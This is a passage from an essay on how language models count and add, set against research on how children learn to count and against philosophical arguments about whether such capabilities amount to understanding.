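For counting, the evidence for a step-by-step procedure is stronger, at least for short lists. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 lists of one to nine items, such as "apple, apple, apple". They then copied the model's internal state at one item into a very short prompt that asked for a count. The state from the fifth apple produced "five" almost every time, and the state from the ninth produced "nine" with a probability of 84%.

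Another experiment tested whether a running count could be moved from one list to another. For example, the last two items of a five-item list might replace the first two of a four-item list. If the model counted the whole list afresh, it would answer 4. If it continued from the count of 5 carried by the transferred items, it would add the two remaining items and answer 7. The model tended to continue from the transferred count, but this was much clearer when the question came before the list, so that the model had already been told what to count. On a scale where 1 would be complete support for this prediction, the average result was 0.90 when the question came first and 0.16 when it came afterwards.

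This counter can restart partway through a list. After two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the state of the last apple gave 4 for apples instead of 6, although a single different item did not restart the count. The model also relied heavily on commas. When the researchers gave every comma the state of the first one, the probability of the correct answer fell by 75 percentage points on lists of identical items and 97 on mixed lists. If larger models also rely on commas, this may help explain why Claude Sonnet 5 counted far fewer items when Dai and Fan replaced the commas with section signs.

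In Qwen2.5, small counts appeared in early layers and larger ones only in later layers. Hasani and colleagues suggest that a model's depth limits how far it can count. This limit might matter for small models, but it seems unlikely that a model could count to several hundred by using a separate layer for every few items.

### Counting towards the end of a line

Models also count without being asked. In text with fixed-width lines, a model can predict a line break only if it tracks how many characters it has read since the last one. This is not easy, because the model receives tokens of varying length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it.

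As a line of text gets longer, the model's representation of the character count moves along a curve in its internal state. Different features respond to different stretches of the curve, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to different locations. Attention heads then compare the count with the maximum line width to estimate how much room is left. Gurnee and colleagues supported this account with interventions, and found character sequences that could disrupt the count.

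The Russian company T-Tech looked for the same mechanism in open models. Its paper, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, reports features that respond most strongly at particular positions in a line, as in Claude. Size alone did not determine how well a model predicted line breaks, so this kind of counting does not appear at a fixed scale. Automatically generated descriptions of the features often missed their role in counting, so studies that rely on such descriptions may overlook it.

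### Counts that don't reach the answer

A model can also give a wrong count even when a probe can read the right one from its internal state. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurred in a word. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than guessing. Qwen and Gemma models usually answered 1 whatever the word. Yet probes could read the correct number from the state of the word's last token more than 80% of the time in most layers, even for words the probes had not been trained on.

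In Qwen2.5-3B, the last two layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 21 percentage points. Most models with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern, which Datta and colleagues describe as the model suppressing a count it has already computed.

This may give the models too much credit. The researchers trained a separate probe for each letter, so a probe for p only had to detect p's. It could have computed the count from information about the word's spelling, even if the model never did. Some of the information was also missing by the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports a similar result for lists of up to ten items. At the point where the model answers, the best readout of the final count was right only 67.5% of the time for a Qwen model and 57% for a Gemma model.

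Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, reports an even sharper contrast. Given the word "apple" ten times, separated only by spaces, Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Yet probes could read the count almost perfectly in nearly every layer. In the smaller model, a late feed-forward block pushed the answer to 8 for every list length tested from 8 to 15.

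Switching that block off didn't reveal a correct count, as it should have if the block were simply covering one up. The smaller model still answered 8 for ten apples, and its answer for twelve changed to 16. The larger model did better when Venkatesh replaced the output of a late block with its average on lists of different words. It was right for 8, 9 and 11 apples, and off by one for 10, 12 and 15.

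The probe results are also weaker than they look. They come from 13 prompts with 3 to 15 repeated words, and each extra word made the prompt longer, so a probe that detected only prompt length would have done equally well.

### What edits to the count can change

Dai and Fan addressed this problem by mixing the items to be counted with other items. In six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, they could read the count and the total length separately. In three of the models, their readout gave the exact count for these mixed lists more often than the model's own answer did.

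On ordinary lists, readouts from early layers gave the exact count between 69% and 96% of the time, and readouts from the last layer were less accurate. Beyond a model's counting capacity, no readout was exact. Early layers still roughly indicated the list's size, but the last layer's readout fell as the true count rose. A model that loses count on a long list therefore doesn't seem to hold the correct count internally.

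Dai and Fan then changed the readable count in the final token's state. The answer stayed the same at almost every layer they tried, so the model was not using that count. When they shifted the count across all the items, starting from the middle layers, the answer moved by 0.2 to 0.5 per added item in three of the models and did not change in the other three.

A larger edit, which replaced the states of the last eight to twelve items with those from another list, was more successful. When the model continued with new items, it carried on exactly from the other list's count in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. These models therefore seem to keep a running count in the items' states, where Hasani and colleagues had found it on much shorter lists.

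### Right answers by an unfamiliar method

Claude's way of adding 36 and 59 is no reason to deny that it can add two-digit numbers, since people who estimate a sum and then check its last digit are also adding. But the trace gives us reason to doubt that a correct answer means the model used column addition, and so to doubt that it will succeed wherever column addition would.

How large a sum the two-path method can handle depends on the accuracy of its rough estimate. Suppose the estimate is usually within 4%. For a sum of about 92, the error is less than 4, so only one number in that range has the right last digit. For a sum of about 920, the error could be 37, which leaves seven or eight numbers with the right last digit. The model would then need another way to find the tens digit. If it extended its table to the last two digits, it would need 10,000 entries instead of 100. A perfect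 score on two-digit sums therefore gives little reason to expect success on long ones.

### Readable counts and wrong answers

A score may also be too low if the model has a correct internal count but gives the wrong answer. This depends on whether a change in the prompt's format is enough to get the right answer. Llama-3.2-3B counted ten apples correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words. Its failure with spaces therefore reflects the format of the test, and it is fair to credit the model with the ability to count ten words. None of these changes helped Llama-3.2-1B. A probe could read a number from its internal state, but information that only an outside instrument can extract is not a capability of the model.

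Such cases also affect how to interpret a step in capability. With spaces between the words, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the wrong count for ten apples and Qwen2.5-3B gave the right one, but Venkatesh's probes could read the count from both models. If the probes were picking up the count and not just the length of the prompt, the larger model was better at getting the number into its answer rather than at counting.

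### What remains hidden in the largest models

Most of these studies examined models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't inspect the internal states of the commercial models that count several hundred items or add 60-digit numbers. Anthropic can inspect its own models, but it traced 36 + 59 in a small one, and the trace left out how attention heads choose which tokens to draw on.

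The methods also work best when a model answers at once, because in reasoning mode part of the computation takes place in the text it writes. Dai and Fan gave Gemma 4 26B a task in which objects swapped places, then transplanted internal states from a different sequence of swaps. This moved many of the model's immediate answers towards that other sequence. With reasoning on, the model reread the written history and undid the effect of the transplant in 38 of 39 cases.

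## Comparison with children learning to count

People who describe language models as developing in stages borrow the idea from child psychology, where learning to count is one of the best-studied examples. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three" long before they can use the words to tell how many things there are. Psychologists have studied what children learn next for decades and still disagree about whether the changes amount to stages.

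### From reciting numbers to using them

The standard test is Give-N, in which a researcher asks a child for a certain number of objects. In *How Counting Represents Number* (Sarnecka and Carey, 2008), children gave plastic lemons to a dinosaur puppet. The researcher asked for one more lemon after a correct response and one fewer after an incorrect one. A child got credit for a number by being right about it at least twice as often as wrong. Giving three lemons when asked for "five" counted as a mistake about "three", so a child who always gave three lemons would not get credit for "three".

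Children's answers follow a regular sequence:

1. At first, the number of objects a child gives has nothing to do with the number word.
2. By the age of 2½ to 3, most English-speaking children give one object for "one" and two or more for any other number.
3. Over the following months they learn "two", then "three" and sometimes "four", but still grab a handful for anything higher.
4. Often more than a year later, they begin to count objects out, and can then give five, six or any other number they can count to.

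The psychologist Karen Wynn described this sequence in the early 1990s, based partly on following the same children over time. Other researchers have since found it in children who speak Japanese, Mandarin and Russian.

Psychologists infer that a child who reaches the fourth step has grasped the cardinal principle, that the last word of a count gives the size of the set. Reciting numbers and pointing to objects aren't enough to show this. Nearly all of the 73 children in Sarnecka and Carey's study could recite the numbers up to ten, and most could point to ten objects one at a time while counting, but only 36 could reliably give five or six lemons when asked. Those 36 counted aloud on 67% of requests for five or six, and the others on 11%.

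An easier test would have made the children look more able. Sarnecka and Carey counted pictures that the children could not see and then asked how many there were. Children who couldn't yet give five lemons still answered with the last word of the count 68% of the time. They had apparently learned how to answer "how many?" without learning what the answer meant. The question can also make people look less able than they are. When another researcher asked undergraduates how many blocks were in a set of 18, they all counted the blocks, but only one repeated the last number.

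The case for a real change at the fourth step is stronger because children's results are consistent across several tests. A child who knows only "one" and "two" also can't choose between pictures of three and four apples, and can't correct a wrong set even when told to count it. Children who have reached the fourth step succeed at all of these tasks.

### What children who can count still don't know

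Sarnecka and Carey thought that these children had also discovered the successor function, the rule that each number is followed by a number exactly one larger. To test this, they put four or five toys in a box, added one or two more, and asked a question such as "Now is it five, or six?" Of the groups they tested, only the children who could count out sets did better than chance.

The children did not do much better, though. *Starting small* (Schneider, Pankonin and colleagues, 2021) reports that they were 67% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it only about a third of the time.

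Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012), in *Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?*, tested 84 children who had passed the Give-N task. Many did not know which of two numbers was larger, or that each number in their counting list was one more than the last. The children did best with very small numbers. Even those who could count past 30 were less likely to know the result of adding one to 25 than to 5. Davidson and colleagues found little evidence that children who learn to count sets also learn a rule about every number they can recite.

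Schneider and colleagues found that children could add one to the small numbers they knew before they could count out larger sets. A child may therefore learn that one more than "two" is "three" as a separate fact. Children don't usually show a general grasp of the successor function until about age six, roughly two years after they pass Give-N. According to *Counting to Infinity*, many American children judge by about age 5½ that numbers never end.

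Some children may know the rule earlier but find it hard to keep track of the toys while thinking about unfamiliar number words. But one study that Schneider and colleagues cite found that practice with the counting list helped children who already passed Give-N and not those who didn't. This suggests that passing the test marks some change in what a child can learn.

A child can have a general procedure for counting out sets but know only scattered facts about the numbers involved. A language model might have the same combination or the opposite one. For example, a model can reproduce the successor rule perfectly because the rule appears in its training text, yet still miscount the items in a list.

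### What makes a change a stage

In *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, Brainerd (1978) distinguishes stages that describe behaviour from stages that explain it. A descriptive stage is a convenient segment of a longer change, which another researcher could divide differently. An explanatory stage needs a cause that researchers can measure separately from the behaviour. Brainerd gives the example of a mother who asks why her one-year-old sucks his thumb and is told that he is in the oral stage. This answer doesn't explain the thumb-sucking if the only sign of the oral stage is behaviour like thumb-sucking.

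Brainerd thought a theory of movement in salamander embryos did better because it linked each new movement, from the first muscle contractions to swimming, to changes in the nervous system that biologists could measure separately from the movements.

Jean Piaget, the most influential stage theorist, relied heavily on the argument that stages are real if children everywhere acquire certain abilities in the same order. Brainerd objected that many such sequences follow from the definitions of the skills. For example, multiplication of whole numbers is repeated addition, so children are bound to learn to add first. If a child seemed able to multiply but not add, the sensible conclusion would be that one of the tests was wrong. The order in which children learn "one", "two" and "three" is more informative, because nothing in the meaning of "three" requires a child to know the word "two" first.

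In 1992 the psychologists Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar proposed statistical signs of a genuine jump, drawn from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that change suddenly when conditions change smoothly. For example, scores should fall into two clusters with few in between, and learners close to the jump should be unusually variable. Another sign is hysteresis, where the jump up and the jump back down happen at different points. A child might discover a better method only when the problems become very easy, then keep using it as they become hard again.

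The psychologist Robert Siegler argued that children seldom replace one way of thinking with another all at once. They have several strategies at a time and gradually change how often they use each one. A child working out 3 + 5 may sometimes count from one, sometimes count on from five, and later remember the answer.

Researchers also disagree about how sharp the steps in learning to count are. Lee and Sarnecka (2011) contrast the account above with one in which children start with approximate meanings for number words and improve continuously. Some of the sharpness may come from the scoring. *Thirty Years of the Give-N Task*, by Wege, Bourque and colleagues, reports that some studies credit children with understanding the cardinal principle if they can give up to four objects, while others require six or ten. Researchers have found children who can give five objects but not six, and these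 children would pass in some studies and fail in others.

### Give-N for machines

Several teams have adapted these tests for AI models. Rane, Ku and colleagues asked Parti, a Google model that generates images from text, for pictures of 1 to 15 common foods and animals. Their study, *Can Generative Multimodal Models Count to Ten?* (2024), compared versions with 350 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. The correlation between the number requested and the number in the picture rose from 0.41 to 0.66 between the two smaller versions, but only to 0.68 in the largest.

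The largest version was fairly reliable up to four and somewhat better than the others at five and six, but it did poorly from seven onwards. Rane and colleagues likened it to children aged about three or four, except that the model lacked the step at which children master all the higher numbers together.

Other results fit the comparison with a child less well. All three versions did surprisingly well with nine objects, which the two larger ones often arranged in a three-by-three grid. Perhaps these grids were common in the training pictures. Unusual descriptions also lowered performance. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the correlation fell from 0.78 for requests such as "four yellow bananas" to 0.49 for ones such as "four blue bananas". The jump between the two smaller versions is also weak evidence of a stage, because their sizes are so far apart.

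In *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025) tested language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on counting the letters or words in a list and on writing a given number of them, from 10 to 100. When told to count and keep track with numbers or marks, even the open models did very well at writing the right number of items. They did much worse at counting the items in a list they were given.

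Many children can answer "how many?" after a count well before they can produce a set of the right size. Language models show the opposite order, probably because a model producing its own list can number each item, which keeps the running count in its text. The two tests therefore make different demands on a model than on a child, so the order of difficulty for children doesn't carry over to models.

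None of the models counted systematically unless told to. This makes them look like the children who grab a handful of lemons, but telling those children to count doesn't help them, whereas it helped the models a great deal. At least when writing lists, the models went wrong because they didn't use a counting procedure they already had.

Hou and colleagues also compared three Llama models. Average accuracy rose from about 10% at 3 billion parameters to 24% at 70 billion, with no sharp threshold. The smallest model's answers were off by more than 200 on average, although the correct number was never above 100, so it must often have overshot by hundreds. When a child grabs a handful of lemons, the size of the hand limits how far the child can overshoot.

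### A model that learned 35 number tasks

These tests compare finished models. *Exploring Early Number Abilities With Multimodal Transformers* (Hein and Diepold, 2024) compares the order of learning. It describes a small transformer trained on 35 tasks, many based on tests for young children. The model received instructions in words and saw a screen with shapes and digits, on which it could move a hand, point, pick things up and say numbers. It learned by predicting the next action in recorded demonstrations. The tasks came in random order, so the training schedule did not determine the order in which the model learned them. The table shows where that order matched the order earlier studies had found in children.

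| Skills compared | Children | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting numbers and counting objects | Recite first | Recites first |
| Counting objects and choosing a set of a given size | Count first | Counts first |
| Comparing sets of objects and using number symbols | Usually compare sets first | Mostly uses symbols first |
| Matching identical digits and naming a digit | Match first | Names first |
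| Pointing to a named digit and naming a digit | Point first | Names first |

The differences have ordinary explanations. The model only had to activate one output to name a digit, while a child has to pronounce a word. Matching digits took the model a long series of actions because it had to move several of them across the screen. In general, the model learned tasks sooner if they were short, varied little between examples and needed little memory.

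On its version of Give-N, the model learned "one" first, then "two", then "three" and "four" at about the same time, and larger numbers later. Its scores rose gradually, although those for numbers above two began to rise faster after about 18 passes through the training examples. Hein and Diepold thought this somewhat resembled the steps in children but did not necessarily mean that the model had discovered a principle. Touching five objects includes touching four, so larger numbers took longer sequences of actions and the model got extra practice with smaller ones. This is similar to Brainerd's point about multiplication, because the structure of the task favours one order whatever the learner is like.

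Some of the tasks resemble Piaget's. In his test of number conservation, a child sees two matching rows of objects, then sees one row spread out, and has to say whether the rows still have the same number. The model learned to point to the row with more objects almost perfectly, but this doesn't show conservation, because it never had to compare the rows before and after one was spread out. The model also learned to sort objects, which children typically manage at seven or eight. It sorted correctly 99% of the time by brightness but only 86% by size, a gap that would not be explained by a single stage at which it learned to put things in order. Sorting by size was probably harder because some of the sizes differed by just a few pixels.

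### Networks that learn what comes next

In *Understanding the Countably Infinite*, Gupta and Varma (2023) studied the successor function in two tiny networks. They trained each network on 80% of the pairs of consecutive numbers from (0, 1) to (98, 99), then tested it on the rest. One network had a separate symbol for every number, like a child who has memorised a list. It got all the training pairs right and none of the others.

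That failure was almost inevitable because each number comes directly after only one other. If the pair 25 and 26 is missing from training, the network has no example in which 26 is the right answer. The other network received the tens and units digits separately, so it could learn from 14 and 15, or 34 and 35, that 5 follows 4 in the units. It got 24% of the new pairs right.

Gupta and Varma suggest that this network is more like an older child who has learned how number words are built. The right representation clearly helped, but the network got only about five in 20 pairs right, while a child who had grasped the rule would get nearly all of them. The network got 93% of its training pairs right, so most of what it knew was still tied to particular numbers, much like the knowledge of the children in Davidson and colleagues' study.

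Chang and Bisk's transformer is a closer parallel to the child who can recite numbers but not count. It had learned that 51 comes after 50 but could not count 51 items.

### How models measure up to the criteria

The evidence differs between small networks that researchers train on a few tasks and general language models.

| Criterion | Small networks | General language models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Depends on the task and format | Similar order of difficulty across several families |
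| Qualitative change | Yes, in some cases of grokking | Yes for induction heads, but not for arithmetic in the models examined |
| Cause measured separately | Yes, in a few networks | Yes for induction heads, but not for long counts or sums |
| Two clusters of scores | Yes, across random seeds | On some tasks |
| Hysteresis | No known test | No known test |

Models best meet the criterion that Brainerd considered most important. Nanda and colleagues could measure a network's circular method of addition before its test scores rose, and other researchers switched induction heads off to see what a model could no longer do. The formation of induction heads is a real explanation for why a model has become good at continuing repeated sequences, because researchers can find the heads without looking at the score. Psychologists have no equally direct way to identify what has changed in a child who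 starts to count out lemons.

But this covers only a few simple skills. When an observer says a commercial model can do longer sums because it has reached a new stage, nobody has measured a cause separate from the improvement itself, so the new stage explains nothing, like Freud's oral stage.

Even in Nanda and colleagues' network, memorised answers and the new general method coexisted for a long time, as Siegler's account would predict. General language models also appear to use several methods together on a single sum. Piantadosi (2012) argued that sudden progress in counting is hard to explain if children only learn which words go with which sets, because such learning should be gradual. This may be true of such simple learning, but grokking shows that a network can improve suddenly after many small adjustments.

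An experiment on hysteresis would be fairly easy with a small network. Researchers could slowly increase the share of long sums in its training data until it learned a general method, then slowly reduce it again. If the network still used the method after the share fell below the level needed to learn it, that would count as hysteresis. To rule out slow forgetting, they would need to repeat the experiment at different speeds.

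Piaget also expected each stage to build on and include the one before. The sharp drop in counting capacity between successive Claude models fits this expectation poorly, since healthy children who have learned to count don't normally show a comparable drop.

### Hard skills before easy ones

Language models that can prove famous theorems still lose count of a few hundred identical items. People learn to count before they learn to prove theorems, so one can safely assume that a number theorist can count out 400 beans.

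It is safe to assume that a person who can prove a theorem about prime numbers can also count 400 beans, because children learn about number from objects and speech years before they read a proof. But the proof doesn't contain the task of counting beans in the way that multiplication contains addition, so a model can consistently do the first and not the second. Its failure to count doesn't mean the proof must be a trick. A language model learns mostly from text, which is full of worked mathematics and contains few long rows of identical items with their totals.

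A four-year-old who passes Give-N may be able to count only to ten or twenty, and a typical 2026 model can count further than that. But the model is less reliable than an older person who knows that the same procedure works for any number and has a way to keep track. So the skills that come easily to people and those that come easily to models overlap a great deal, but one can't infer from a model's advanced skills that it has the simpler ones a person would have.

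A teacher doesn't need to check whether a pupil who can do algebra can also count. But a language model that can do algebra still needs a separate test for each simpler skill, over the range in which someone intends to rely on that skill.

### Whether some milestones come in a shared order

Some people suspect that certain abilities arrive in a similar order in any learner. Language models seem to learn grammar before meaning, as in the sequence that *Developmental Stages of GPTs* proposes. An AI system that moves around a simulated world might learn at a predictable point that objects still exist when they are out of sight. If the order were reliable enough, the last milestone a system had passed would indicate how much it had left to learn.

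Liu, Sun and colleagues found that models from four families reached a fixed level of accuracy on many tasks in a similar order, and Hein and Diepold's model learned several counting skills in the same order as children. The model learned small sets before large ones, even though Hein and Diepold mostly gave it both equally often. Children may therefore learn small numbers first for reasons beyond hearing and seeing them more often in everyday life, so frequency is probably not the whole explanation.

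Most of this agreement could still come from the tasks. If one task takes more steps than another, or includes it, almost any learner will find it harder. A proper test would use skills that don't contain one another and take about the same number of steps, such as recognising that a hidden object still exists and judging which of two sets is larger. Researchers would write down the expected order in advance, then train systems with different designs, random seeds and kinds of experience. Five such skills have 120 possible orders, so a correct prediction would be unlikely by chance.

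The researchers would also need to change the training examples so that a supposedly late skill was common and an early one rare. If the skills still appeared in the same order, the case for a shared sequence would be much stronger. A reversal would suggest that the original order reflected what the systems had practised more than how minds develop.

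## Whether a capability amounts to understanding

Suppose a language model could add numbers of any length without a calculator and hardly ever made a mistake. Someone could still say it understood addition no better than a pocket calculator does. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what the calculator lacks, so they also disagree about what a sudden gain in a model's scores could show.

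### Reliable and flexible use

Perhaps the calculator does too little. It can't find the mistake in a restaurant bill, make up a word problem or explain what 5 + 3 has to do with apples. If a system could do all of this reliably, including in unfamiliar situations, some people would say that it understood addition, whatever was going on inside it. The philosopher Michael Dummett took a similar view of language, in a passage that Ned Block quotes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Dummett thought that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, we would have as much right to say that it knows what words mean as we have with a person, even if its mechanisms were entirely different.

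A staged gain can show more about understanding on this account than on the others, because here understanding addition better means being able to do more with it. But the gain is evidence only about the abilities tested, and three-digit sums are a small part of what people do with addition. The case for understanding would be much stronger if the same model also became better at finding mistakes and setting problems.

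### The right internal organisation

Beckmann and Queloz look inside the system instead. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and they describe three tiers of it.

A model has conceptual understanding of a thing when it connects the different forms in which that thing appears. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, researchers found a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they amplified the feature, the model described itself as the bridge, so the feature influenced the model's output.

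The next tier, state-of-the-world understanding, connects concepts into facts and can track changes. The best example is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without receiving the rules or a picture of the board. Using probes, researchers could read from its internal state whether each square was empty or held a disc belonging to the current player or the opponent. When they altered this information, the network produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

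In the highest tier, principled understanding, a compact method replaces many memorised cases. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the network that learned to add by rotating around a circle.

The pocket calculator is a problem for this account, because it also has a compact method that covers every sum it can display. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network discovered its method, whereas engineers built the calculator's. But most children learn column addition from a teacher, and we still think they can understand it. A better reply is that the calculator has no concepts for its method to connect, though the circular network has hardly any either.

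If understanding depends on internal organisation, a staged gain in scores is little evidence of it until somebody finds the mechanism behind the gain. Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that we can't tell from even broad success whether a model relies on a unifying principle or many shallow heuristics. The timing of a gain can also mislead, as it did with the circular network, which developed its method before its scores jumped.

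### Contact with what the words refer to

For Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, what matters is a link between language and something outside it. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of things that speakers intend to communicate. To understand an expression is to work out the intention behind it. A model that learns only by predicting text receives the expressions but never the intentions, so they argue that it can't learn the relation between the two.

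They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to predict what one islander will reply to the other. It can imitate small talk, and when one islander describes how to build a coconut catapult, "Cool idea, great job!" still passes as a real reply. But when she is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer, because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks.

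John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, is an older argument of this kind. A person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules in books. The answers are perfect, but Searle concluded that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Critics often reply that the whole system of person, books and rules understands, even though the person does not.

A gain in scores could count against Bender and Koller's argument but not against Searle's, because Searle assumes from the start that the room gives perfect answers. Bender and Koller expect a system trained only on text to fail a sufficiently sensitive test. *To Dissect an Octopus* describes an appendix in which they ran a small test, giving GPT-2 prompts about the bear attack and some simple arithmetic, and got no correct or useful answers. They argued that no pure language model could correctly complete one of the prompts,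 "Three plus five equals". In the same year GPT-3, which also learned only by predicting text, got every two-digit sum in its test right.

That prediction clearly failed, but its failure does not refute the whole argument. *To Dissect an Octopus* points out that the octopus scenarios were illustrations rather than diagnostic tests, and Bender and Koller could accept that a model adds correctly while denying that it knows what "five" means. But each capability they accept in this way makes their theory less useful for predicting what models will be able to do.

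Arithmetic also fits their argument poorly. In another of their examples, a model learns Java from code alone, without receiving any program's inputs and outputs, which on their definition give the program its meaning. But ordinary text about arithmetic contains many inputs and outputs, such as "3 + 5" followed by "8". And when a model counts the a's in a prompt, the things it counts are in the prompt. A text-only model still has no link between "five" and five lemons on a table. Models that also learn from pictures may have one, but the argument does not cover them.

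### Knowing why the answer is right

Other philosophers think that understanding a subject means grasping the explanations in it. A person who understands column addition knows that a carried 1 stands for ten of the units to its right, and can therefore adapt the method. In base 8, where each column is worth eight times the one to its right, 347 + 256 works like this:

1. 7 + 6 is thirteen, which is one eight and 5, so write 5 and carry 1.
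2. 4 + 5 + 1 is ten, which is one eight and 2, so write 2 and carry 1.
3. 3 + 2 + 1 is 6, and the answer is 625.

Someone who had learned the ordinary method by rote would probably write 603.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that the circular network already satisfies the main conditions for this kind of understanding, because its method relies on facts of geometry that explain the sums. This seems too generous, because the network can't apply those facts to a new problem or tell a good explanation of its method from a bad one. Similarly, many children who pass Give-N can count out a set without knowing that each number is one more than the last.

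A jump in correct arithmetic answers is weak evidence that a model knows why they are correct. A jump in the quality of its explanations is only slightly stronger evidence, because the training text contains so many explanations of carrying. Success with an invented number system, in which one column carries at seven and the next at twelve, would be more convincing.

### Block's table of conversations

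Block was arguing against the view that behaviour is enough. He begins by giving it a strong form, on which intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. By "intelligence" he meant something like the possession of thought or reason, but his argument applies equally well to understanding:

1. A typed conversation of limited length, such as an hour, can go in only a finite number of ways.
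2. In principle, programmers could list every such conversation in which one side responds sensibly throughout.
3. A machine could store the list. After each remark, it would find a stored conversation that began with everything typed so far, and send the next line.
4. The machine would respond sensibly whatever anybody typed.
5. It would have no intelligence, because it would only be looking up lines that its programmers had thought of.
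6. The capacity to respond sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its responses.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If that is right, step 4 must leave out some difference between the machine's conversation and a person's. One possible difference is that a list completed last year contains nothing about this morning's news, though Block could ask for a new list every day.

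A more common reply is that nobody could build the machine. If someone typing a message has just 20 reasonable choices for each word, there are 20^100, or about 10^130, ways to type the first hundred words. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so any real system that could handle all these conversations would have to produce its replies from something far smaller than a list.

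This does not refute Block, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if we can coherently describe something that fits it but has no intelligence. But the size of the table changes what we can infer from behaviour in practice. A table of every sum of two 60-digit numbers would need about 8 × 10^119 entries, so GPT-5, which gets most such sums right, can't be looking them up.

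A patchwork of heuristics is much harder to rule out, because it can be small. Claude's method for 36 + 59 included a table of last digits, which needs only 100 entries and helps with every sum. The argument from size therefore supports inferring some kind of compact internal structure from good behaviour, but not a general procedure.

Block accepts that a system could be intelligent without working as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. Denying that they were intelligent would be, in his words, "crude human chauvinism". He objects to the table because it does no thinking of any kind.

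### Kripke's quus

Block's machine shows that different processes can produce the same answers. Saul Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, argued in 1982 that the same answers can also fit different rules. Barman and colleagues start from his argument.

Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
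x quus y = 5, otherwise.

So 20 quus 30 is 50, the same as 20 plus 30, but 68 quus 57 is 5, whereas 68 plus 57 is 125. When this person first meets "68 + 57" and answers 125, a sceptic asks how they know that they have not meant quus by "plus" all along. The sceptic then argues as follows:

1. The person has worked out only a finite number of sums, all with numbers below 57.
2. Plus and quus give the same answers to all of them.
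3. The person's past answers therefore don't determine which function they meant.
4. Nothing else about the person determines it either. If they once told themselves to "count the two groups together", the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.
5. There is therefore no fact about which function they meant, and nothing justifies 125 over 5.

Some models behave as if they were computing quus, though it sounds far-fetched as an account of a person. Barman and colleagues' small models computed a function that agreed with addition only up to about the length of the longest numbers in their training.

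Most replies to the sceptic reject step 4. One reply is that the person was always disposed to answer 125, even if nobody asked. But people are also disposed to make mistakes with long sums, so a disposition shows what someone would answer rather than what they should. Barman and colleagues add that the sceptic can ask how anyone knows the disposition is for plus rather than quus.

Another reply is that plus is simpler than quus, so a learner that prefers simple rules will settle on it. Weight decay gives some networks such a preference. That preference is a good reason to expect plus rather than quus, but it doesn't satisfy the sceptic, who wants to know what makes plus the rule the person meant and not just the one they were more likely to learn. Theories of learning from an endless supply of examples have a similar weakness, because at any moment the learner has seen only finitely many.

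Kripke's own solution was that an answer is correct because other speakers would accept it and would correct a different one. Barman and colleagues think this works better for people than for models, since other speakers keep correcting a person, while a model under test faces a fixed set of questions. That contrast is too sharp, because developers and users also correct models, and some of those corrections become training data.

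Beckmann and Queloz describe two accounts of what makes it correct or incorrect for a model to apply a concept. The first, which is close to Kripke's solution, requires only that other people can assess the result. On the second, training gives an internal state a function by selecting it for its effects, much as evolution gave the heart the function of pumping blood. The sceptic can repeat the original question against the second account, because plus and quus have the same effects on every example used in training.

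### Whether inspecting the mechanism answers the sceptic

Researchers can look for the rule directly in a model, which they can't do in a person. A network that computed quus would need a part that detected numbers of 57 or more. If researchers found that a model applied one carrying rule in every column and had no such part, they would have excellent evidence that it would add correctly at untested lengths. They don't need to extrapolate for the circular network, because it has few enough possible sums to check them all.

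This answers the practical question of what the model will do next, but it doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, because every real mechanism has limits. A model that carries correctly will still run out of memory when the numbers are long enough and give a wrong answer. We can call this a breakdown, rather than the correct execution of a quus-like rule, only if we have already decided that the model's task was addition, and we can't determine that from the mechanism.

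The same would be true if we inspected a brain, so Kripke's argument is no reason to deny understanding to models while granting it to people. Barman and colleagues conclude from it that we should not expect models to learn rules from a finite number of uses, but people also learn addition from a finite number of sums. The collapse in the experiments is better evidence against their models.

### When a human test stops working

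In *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?*, a 2020 post on LessWrong, Douglas Summers-Stay tested GPT-2 with some of the methods teachers use to distinguish understanding from memory. He accepted that GPT-2 had no senses or conscious experience, so it could not understand the world the way someone who had lived in it does. But a person who never fought in Vietnam can still understand the war in an abstract way from reading about it. Such a person can define terms, use them in sentences, summarise, supply details and answer questions in their own words. GPT-2 could do all of these with suitable prompts, which he called "understanding for most practical purposes".

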